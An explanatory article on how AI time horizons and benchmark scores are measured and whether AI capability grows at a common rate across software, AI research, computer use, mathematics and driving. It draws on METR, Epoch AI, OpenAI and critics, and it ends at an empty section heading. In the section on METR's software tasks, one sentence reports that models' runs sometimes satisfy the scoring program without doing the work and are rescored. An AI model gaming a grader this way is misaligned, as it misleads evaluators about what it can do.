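# Whether AI capability grows at the same speed across occupations and kinds of work

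## How AI progress on different kinds of work is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do part of the work of many occupations, including programming, accounting, graphic design and scientific research. Their performance is uneven, and a system that finishes a day-long programming job may still fail at design commissions that freelancers complete routinely. Research groups track this by giving AI models the same tasks they give skilled people, and repeating the tests as new models come out. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Most attention goes to frontier models, those among the most capable when released.

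Uneven performance can have two different causes. AI may be further behind on design than on software but improving at the same speed, in which case it will reach today's software level on design after a predictable delay. Or it may be improving more slowly on design, in which case the delay will keep growing. To tell which is happening, researchers need test results from several dates. They also need scales that mean the same thing in both fields, which is the harder requirement to meet.

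### Time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested models on 170 tasks of varying length. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. They then had each AI model try each task about eight times and scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

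They used these results to calculate a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability (50% unless said otherwise). A model with a one-minute horizon has a roughly even chance of completing a task as long as the Wikipedia question. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs, which is usually several times less than the human time. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

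The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, like new hires or outside contractors. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Human task time therefore means the time taken by a skilled person who is new to the project. Work that takes this person two hours might take someone who maintains the project 7 to 24 minutes.

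### Reading a horizon off the success curve

The calculation runs on odds. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, because success is four times as likely as failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio: 0 at a 50% chance, about 1.4 at 80%, about 4.6 at 99%, and the same values with a minus sign at 20% and 1%. Kwa and colleagues assume that a model's log-odds fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. For a model with a 50% horizon h and a task of length L:

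log-odds of success = b × (log₂ h − log₂ L)

When L equals h the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, as it should be. The number b is the length slope, here the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts its average on the software tasks at roughly 0.6 per doubling. A model with that slope and a one-hour horizon would have these chances:

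| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. That length is 1.386 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, a factor of about five, so the one-hour model has an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found factors of four to six in their data.

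*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a simple explanation for why requiring a bit more reliability greatly shortens a model's horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. It treats a long task as a chain of independent steps that must all succeed. If each step fails 1% of the time, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, an 80% chance of completing 22, and a 99% chance of completing one. Raising each step's success rate from 99% to 99.5% halves the error rate and doubles all three step counts. The chain predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but in the data it is four to six times shorter, probably because tasks of equal length vary widely in how hard they are for a model.

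In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, used the same reasoning to help explain why AI models with a one-hour horizon had not automated email, even though an email rarely takes an hour. Extending the curve to 99% reliability gave a horizon of under a minute. Epoch AI also pointed to missing context, since a model did not know the user's schedule or what the user had said in a meeting. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. METR estimates that doing so would require about 300 highly varied tasks at every length.

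Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks, because it is read from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated both horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, after changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply.

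### Completion rates and win-or-tie rates

Measuring a time horizon requires tasks of many lengths, and length has to predict difficulty. Where either condition isn't met, researchers use a simpler measure, the completion rate, which is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model finishes to a stated standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a completion rate for freelance projects. It calls this the automation rate and defines it as the share of projects where the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

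A closely related measure, the win-or-tie rate, is the share of comparisons in which experts rate an AI model's work as equal to or better than a professional's. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts from the occupation rank the two pieces of work without knowing which is which. In one accounting task, which *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses as an illustration, the professional and the model each prepare a profit-and-loss statement for a band's autumn tour from the same request and files. Because ties count for both sides, two equally good workers can each score above 50%. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties and the rest split evenly, each has a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

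All of these rates depend on which tasks are in the set. The one-hour model in the table would score 77% on a benchmark of 15-minute tasks and 23% on a benchmark of four-hour tasks. If the short tasks were accounting and the long ones design, a reader might conclude that AI was far better at accounting. The score also depends on the grading standard, since "usable" is a lower bar than "as good as the professional's". Raw scores of 77% in one field and 23% in another are therefore not evidence of a gap in ability until someone has worked out how difficult each set is.

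*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses a statistical fit to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale. This is possible because many models have been tested on several benchmarks. The method works only if the benchmarks have enough models in common.

### Why percentage points mislead

Comparing percentage-point changes in completion rates does not cancel out a constant difference in difficulty, because a ten-point gain requires a larger rise in log-odds near 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5. If a model line's log-odds rise by 0.15 a month, which at a slope of 0.6 means its horizon doubles every four months, the first gain takes under three months and the second almost seventeen.

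This matters for judging whether design is improving more slowly than other work. Suppose AI gains log-odds at that same monthly rate on two benchmarks, starting at a 2% completion rate on one and 50% on the other. After a year, the rates are 11% and 86%, gains of 9 and 36 points, so AI seems to have barely improved on the harder benchmark. In the second year, it gains 32 points on the harder benchmark, reaching 43%, but only 11 on the easier one, reaching 97%. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) bases its projections for text-based work on the same S-shaped path.

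Log-odds measure progress better than percentages do, but they are imperfect. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that the distances between models depend on the curve the analyst chose. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well but would space the models differently, and without an assumed curve the data show only how the models rank. This objection is serious for comparisons between kinds of work, because they assume that the curve has the same shape for each kind.

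There is evidence that task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty even within software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and let the data determine how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress in a field will therefore seem to speed up while its horizon crosses a range where difficulty hardly rises with length.

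### One growth rate or several

Where horizons grow exponentially, one line describes each domain (each kind of work):

log₂ h = a + g·t

Here h is the horizon of the best available models, t is calendar time in months, and g is the growth rate in doublings per month, so the doubling time of h is 1/g months. The constant a sets the horizon at the starting date. The difference in a between two domains determines their offset, which is the gap between them at one date, expressed as either a ratio of horizons or a lag in months.

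Under the common-rate hypothesis, the growth rate *g* is the same in every domain and only the starting level *a* differs. Under the different-rates hypothesis, *g* differs persistently between domains, so the gaps between them widen or close.

Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes in one domain and 2 minutes in another, a 50-fold gap. METR's 2025 comparison found gaps of about this size between software and operating a computer through its screen. Let the stronger domain double every four months, about the pace that METR found there on its software tasks from 2024 to early 2025. The weaker domain either keeps up or doubles every eight months:

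| | Now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger domain, doubling every 4 months | 100 min | 800 min | 6,400 min |
| Weaker domain, doubling every 4 months | 2 min | 16 min | 128 min |
| Ratio if both double every 4 months | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Weaker domain, doubling every 8 months | 2 min | 5.7 min | 16 min |
| Ratio if the weaker doubles every 8 months | 50 | 141 | 400 |

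If the rates are equal, the weaker domain lags the stronger one by log₂(50) × 4 months, or about 23 months, for as long as the rates hold. If the rates differ, there is no single lag. After two years, the weaker domain is where the stronger one was 35 months earlier, but at its own rate it needs another 69 months to reach the level the stronger one has by then. If the weaker domain instead doubled every three months, it would still take more than five and a half years to close the 50-fold gap.

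A flatter relation between task length and success shortens a horizon's doubling time, even if success rates improve no faster. If the log-odds of success rise by c per month and fall by b with each doubling of task length, the horizon doubles every b/c months. Mertens and colleagues find a much flatter slope, 0.27 per *tenfold* increase in length, or about 0.08 per doubling. A monthly gain of 0.15 in log-odds would double the horizon every four months at a slope of 0.6 per doubling, but about every 16 days at 0.08. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. METR considers a slope below 0.25 per doubling too weak for a meaningful horizon.

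Errors in the human times affect estimated growth rates less than offsets. If every task takes twice as long as recorded, every horizon doubles, which changes the offset a but not the growth rate g. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with various errors in the human times. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend, for instance if stronger professionals had done the harder tasks, and the analysis could not test for that.

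AI progress in one domain can appear to lag progress in another simply because their benchmarks timed different kinds of people. If one benchmark times newcomers and another times insiders, the 5-to-18-fold difference in their times that Kwa and colleagues found would amount to 9 to 17 months of apparent lag at a four-month doubling time.

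## Software engineering and AI research tasks

Software has the longest record of any kind of work, because METR has estimated time horizons for models going back to GPT-2, from 2019. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours has a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

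METR connects each model to software that lets it run commands and work through many steps, and runs it six separate times on each task. Reviewers look for runs that satisfied the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. A task has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

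### The growth rate since 2019

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching roughly an hour. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. Growth looked somewhat faster by that summer, when ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024 and 210 over the long run. The same post said there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then, but the newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours.

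METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new set. It reused its old estimates for models released before 2023, which is one reason the long-run figure barely changed.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks | Growth in a year at the newer rate |
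|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times are shorter with a later starting date on both the original and the enlarged set of tasks, so the new tasks explain only part of the speed-up. They made measured growth faster by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the enlarged set has a slightly different spread of difficulty, which can happen when a group adds tasks without a strict rule for choosing them.

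METR's estimates became less precise as models began to solve most of its longest tasks. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 3 hours to about 12. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval spans thirteen months of progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide range to a shortage of tasks long enough to make the model fail half the time. The set had only 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also measured human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks it put at eight hours or more.

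In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends. The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own.

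In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), or growing roughly tenfold a year, and reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The November doubling time is much faster than the long-run rate but slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024, so it is not evidence of a further acceleration.

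The 27-hour horizon also gives a rough check on forecasts. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. After Opus 4.6 she called this much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. The 27 hours is close to her January guess, but it was measured on harder tasks than she had in mind, which shortens the horizon, so her second guess may not be as far off as it looks.

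Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will remain a meaningful measure for such long tasks. Several people can usefully share a month-long project, though not the debugging of one failing test, and a project of several years nearly always breaks down into smaller pieces. If most long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a week or two, an AI that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of almost any size, and the difference between a 200-hour and a 2,000-hour horizon would matter little. She expects this to work only in part, because dividing a six-month project into pieces that can be completed without understanding the whole might itself take two months.

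### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are rough. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for failed human attempts, averages over very few people, and tasks that no one completed. METR averages only the successful times, which leaves out the hours of people who gave up and makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Accounting for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% even when the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate.

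An error that affects only the long tasks would distort the measured growth rate, and METR has mostly had to estimate those tasks' times rather than measure them. Suppose the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times and the times for short tasks were right. Over 20 months at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would appear to double about 5.6 times when it had really doubled about 4.6 times, so the true doubling time would be about 4.4 months. Even an error this large would leave growth well ahead of the long-run rate. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and growth would look slower than it is.

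The choice of tasks has so far affected the measured growth rate more than estimates of the times humans take have. Replacing the 170-task set with the 228-task set shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, which also distorts the growth rate. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so models crossed most of that range between 2023 and early 2025, and their horizons would have grown quickly then even with modest gains in ability. This could explain part of the speed-up in the January table, but not the growth since then from one hour to 27, because above 30 minutes difficulty again rises with length at a nearly steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

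When comparing kinds of work, the growth rate for software can therefore be trusted to within perhaps 20% or 30%, but the level for software is uncertain by a factor of two or more. At the current pace, a factor of two equals 3.6 months of lag. That uncertainty is tolerable when another domain trails software by years, but it is a serious problem when the gap is only a few months.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

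The November update also included open-ended tasks because they resemble the parts of AI research that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. This is a demanding test, since the judges build evaluations for a living and "useful" presumably meant something they might want to run. The result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human designs the same researchers would call useful, which is surely below 100%.

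The other task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The models only had to judge work they had not produced, so weak writing or a lack of initiative cannot explain the result. METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 had included a conceptual reasoning test called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, as well as a task to conduct open-ended research and write it up. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the shift to more creative evaluations, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

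Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, though how fast is much harder to determine. A model that produces no useful designs could be close to its first good one or years away from it, and the log-odds of a 0% success rate are not finite. The results show that within AI research, models' judgment lags behind their coding, but they leave open how fast that judgment is improving. Epoch AI is similarly cautious about its own finding that AI progress has accelerated, because the acceleration appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

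### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

METR built its tasks for testing, whereas OpenAI has started publishing figures on the work that its own researchers hand to coding agents, AI models that can write and run programs over many steps. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. A November follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents' performance remained uneven.

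AI agents' success rates vary widely across kinds of technical work. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that agents finish, on average, 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79% success rate for checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Agents fail 75% of the time at complex coding on inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

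Success rates of 79% and 25% are 2.4 apart in log-odds. If both kinds of task took people equally long, and success fell with length as it does on METR's tasks, this would be a 16-fold difference in time horizon, or about 14 months of progress at the current rate. Tasks within a single research department can therefore differ by a good part of a gap like the 50-fold one between software and screen-based computer use. But task length may explain some of the difference. If a typical check took half an hour and a typical piece of inference coding took four hours, length alone would account for three quarters of the difference in log-odds.

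### Naam's case against the benchmark trend

Naam (2026) also uses OpenAI's figures to dispute the whole METR trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time horizons on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. METR's own findings support part of this argument. Its early work found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in a later study their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

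Naam compares 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. To get the predicted horizons, Naam takes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converts that score into a METR-style horizon. For the same models, the predicted horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A reconstruction of the frontier on September 1, 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than predicted by either an extrapolation of METR's chart or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress.

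In an addendum, Naam addresses the objection that the index may be the wrong measure. The objection is strong for the larger ratios. A frontier of 26.7 hours at 80% success is far above anything METR has measured, since its November maximum of 27 hours is for 50% success. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so the 80% horizon on METR's new tasks would be 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The claim of "tens of times" therefore still holds when measurement replaces extrapolation, but "more than a hundred times" does not.

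Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. METR found in early November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, but Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Even if Anthropic is far ahead, that cannot explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores predict.

The objection that some delegated tasks are impossible has more force, at least against the choice of 80%. A researcher may ask for a result that the data cannot give, or for a repair to something that isn't broken. Such failures occur at every length, and they hardly affect a 50% horizon but devastate an 80% one. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon at all. A smaller share is enough to fit OpenAI's numbers. With METR's slope and no impossible tasks, 46% success at about three hours implies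 an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. If one task in eight is impossible, it implies 12 minutes, which is what Naam's ratios give. A flatter slope would fit as well, so the match does not prove that one in eight is right. It does show how much the answer depends on the success rate chosen:

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's new tasks | 27 hours | 4.5 to 7 hours |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
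| Ratio | 12 | 22 to 34 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks, leaving out one in eight as impossible | 3.2 hours | 37 minutes |
| Ratio | 8 | 7 to 11 |

A roughly eight-fold gap remains, and it may come largely from the unit of measurement. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's hours are presumably those of researchers who know their own code. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own maintainers, so three hours of an OpenAI researcher's work could be 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale, a range that includes 27 hours. Even if this explains the gap, Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not let a company's staff hand over 27 hours of their own work, and METR has said the same about its eight-hour horizons.

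None of this answers the claim about growth, because a constant share of impossible tasks, or a constant difference between newcomers' hours and insiders' hours, lowers the internal horizon without changing its doubling time. A change in what people delegate could slow the measured growth. OpenAI's September report found agents handling increasingly complex tasks, as one would expect when staff come to trust them with more. On METR's trend, the log-odds of success on a fixed set of tasks rise by about 0.17 a month. If the tasks staff delegate also became harder by 0.1 in log-odds each month at the same length, the internal horizon would seem to double every nine months instead of every 3.6. Changes in delegation can also make growth look faster, since people who learn what agents are bad at may keep that work for themselves.

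Four months is also a short period for judging a trend. METR's figures imply that the horizon should have slightly more than doubled between June and October, but at 80% success a small change in the share of hopeless requests could hide that. Running each new model on the same sample of old requests would show whether a change in results came from better agents or harder requests. Until OpenAI or Google does this, METR's fixed tasks are better evidence of how fast AI is progressing, though the companies' records better show how much of their work AI can do now.

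## Nine benchmarks placed on one scale

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons for kinds of work well outside its own task set, including mathematics contests, operating a computer through its screen, and driving. This was the first direct test of the common-rate hypothesis. METR ran almost no new experiments. It chose nine existing benchmarks where many frontier models had public scores and where it could estimate how long the tasks take people, then used the scores to estimate horizons. The horizon lengths it found are now out of date, since the software horizon has grown from about 100 minutes to 27 hours. The growth rates still matter because the hypothesis is about whether they differ between kinds of work.

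### From test scores to horizons

Few benchmarks come with timed human attempts, so METR used whatever records it could find. Their quality varies a lot:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software projects | Estimates collected by OpenAI, for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | One METR researcher's usual times on similar problems: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
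| MATH | Contest mathematics | The same researcher's attempts at 28 problems, 24 of them successful |
| Mock AIME | A harder mathematics contest | The 180 minutes allowed for 15 questions, assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest |
| GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions for experts | Times from two experts per question |
| OSWorld | Computer tasks, done from images of the screen | Length of human demonstrations |
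| WebArena | Tasks on websites, done from the page's underlying code | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Driving with a person ready to take over | Distance driven, at assumed speeds |

The SWE-bench times are estimates for someone who knows the code, while the times for METR's own tasks were measured on newcomers. This difference affects the levels but not the growth rates.

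Because people sometimes fail at tasks, METR divided the human time by the human success rate for OSWorld, MATH and AIME. This gives the expected total time if people try one after another until somebody succeeds, so a ten-minute problem that half of people can solve counts as 20 minutes. METR did not do this for its own software tasks, where people often failed for reasons that wouldn't affect an AI, so the software horizons may look low by comparison.

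The next correction is for guessing. Let p be the chance of success from the log-odds formula, and c the chance of getting the answer right by luck. The predicted score is then:

score = c + (1 − c) × p

METR set c to zero for free-form answers, to 1/n for questions with n options, and to 1/1000 for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On four-option questions, a model facing tasks exactly as long as its horizon has p = 50% and should score 62.5%.

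METR's next step depended on how much detail was public. LiveCodeBench has separate results for easy, medium and hard problems, so METR could estimate both the horizon and the length slope of each model by choosing the pair that makes the observed scores most likely. A single overall score can't determine both, so where only that was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon whose predicted score matched the real one. For example, if every task took ten minutes and a model scored 20%, its log-odds of success would be −1.39. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 puts the horizon 2.3 doublings below ten minutes, at about two minutes.

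METR excluded a benchmark from the main comparison if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25 per doubling of task length. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. For the remaining benchmarks, METR kept the models that set a new record when they came out and drew a trend line through them that could bend.

### What METR found

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
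|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Competitive programming, mathematics and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Derived from miles between takeovers | About 20 months (0.6 doublings a year) |
| Video understanding | None, because length does not predict difficulty | None |

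The computer-use result is the best evidence here for a common growth rate. As of March 2025, the horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than in the other domains but was growing at about the same pace, so METR describes computer use as roughly two years behind. If domains that are far behind also tended to grow slowly, we would expect slower growth in computer use. METR has since summarised the whole comparison as similar exponential trends at different levels, which is close to the common-rate hypothesis.

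That summary makes the growth rates sound more similar than they are. A two-month doubling time means 64-fold growth in a year and a six-month one means fourfold, so domains at the two ends of the range would move 16-fold further apart every year. METR warns that each benchmark's result is fairly noisy, which probably explains some of the spread. The doubling times also cover different periods, because METR measured each one over the time models took to progress from a benchmark's shortest tasks to its longest. But the doubling time was about three months for Mock AIME and about 20 months for self-driving, and noise is unlikely to explain that difference.

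METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. It suggested that even in domains where AI could replace people for only seconds to minutes, horizons might reach days to weeks within five years. That forecast depends heavily on how quickly horizons double in each domain. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour working week takes about ten doublings, or about three and a half years if horizons double every four months. At the 20-month doubling time for self-driving, it would take about 17 years.

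### Why video has no horizon

On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a slope of only about 0.15 per doubling of video length. If the curve is extended, success would fall to 50% at a length of more than 1,000 minutes, but no video in the test is longer than an hour.

One reason is that a person can skim a long video, so its length doesn't measure working time. METR also checked whether long videos are mostly irrelevant footage by running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions in another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the segments that contain each answer. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to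 answer.

The same problem can occur within software. SWE-Lancer consists of freelance programming jobs with known prices, and price should be a decent proxy for hours of work. But OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones, and the METR researcher who reviewed the method's limits in January 2026 couldn't explain why (METR).

Leaving such benchmarks out is sensible, but then only domains where difficulty rises with length, as it does in software, can provide evidence for or against a common rate. Nguyen and Fithian note that AI models can still be compared on a single scale of ability when human time is a poor predictor of difficulty. They also say that a useful horizon requires length to predict difficulty, and to do so about equally well at every length. METR's exclusion rule tests only the first condition, so its software tasks pass easily even though the relation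 is flat between 2 and 30 minutes. METR had little chance of seeing a similar flat stretch in benchmarks with only three difficulty levels or a single overall score.

### How firm the computer-use result is

For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so its estimate of the doubling time rises and falls with the slope it assumed. Suppose all tasks take ten minutes and the best score rises from 20% to 50% in a year:

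| Slope per doubling | Horizon at the start | Horizon after a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 seconds | 10 minutes | 2.6 months |
| 0.6 | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 5.2 months |
| 1.2 | 4.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 10.4 months |

Slopes do differ this much. For LiveCodeBench's slope to match the slope on METR's software tasks, its hard problems would have to take 40 times as long as its easy ones. METR estimates that they take five times as long, which implies a slope of about 1.4. If OSWorld had the same slope, its doubling time would be about nine months instead of four, and computer use would be falling behind software.

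METR tested the overall-score method on benchmarks for which it also had detailed results. On its own software tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones and always within a factor of two. But on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, the overall-score method gave faster growth than the detailed one, probably because AIME lacked data on early models and the other two had slopes that differed from 0.6. Three cases don't establish a bias, but they suggest that METR's estimate of growth in computer use is more likely to be too high than too low. METR also assumed the slope for OSWorld, so that benchmark could not fail the exclusion rule. METR put task-by-task results for OSWorld and WebArena first on its list of follow-up work.

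What held the models back is also not entirely clear. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined, often after the model had planned the right steps. A single improvement in clicking could fix many of these failures, which would make the horizon jump instead of growing steadily. Clicking may not be the only problem, since models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read the page's code.

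Computer use was the only benchmarked domain with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such domains usually catch up, keep pace or stagnate. Other such domains certainly exist. For example, METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, but a single measurement doesn't show a trend. The benchmarks also leave out most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

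### Benchmarks and their lifespans

Even with perfect data, the choice of benchmarks could make growth rates look alike. Developers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, as METR says of its own practice. Suppose a benchmark's tasks all take about the same time, the slope is 0.6, and the best score rises from 10% to 90% in two years. The log-odds rise by 4.4, which is 7.3 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.3 months. If the same rise takes three years, the doubling time is 4.9 months. Any benchmark whose scores rise this much in two to three years will therefore fall within METR's range of two to six months, whatever its subject. Developers would seldom build such a benchmark for a field where the rise takes 15 years.

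This objection is much more serious for the newer, narrower benchmarks than for METR's software trend, which covers tasks that take from seconds to many hours and models going back to 2019. METR itself raised the possibility of such a selection effect, and added that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to train models on them.

### Self-driving, then and now

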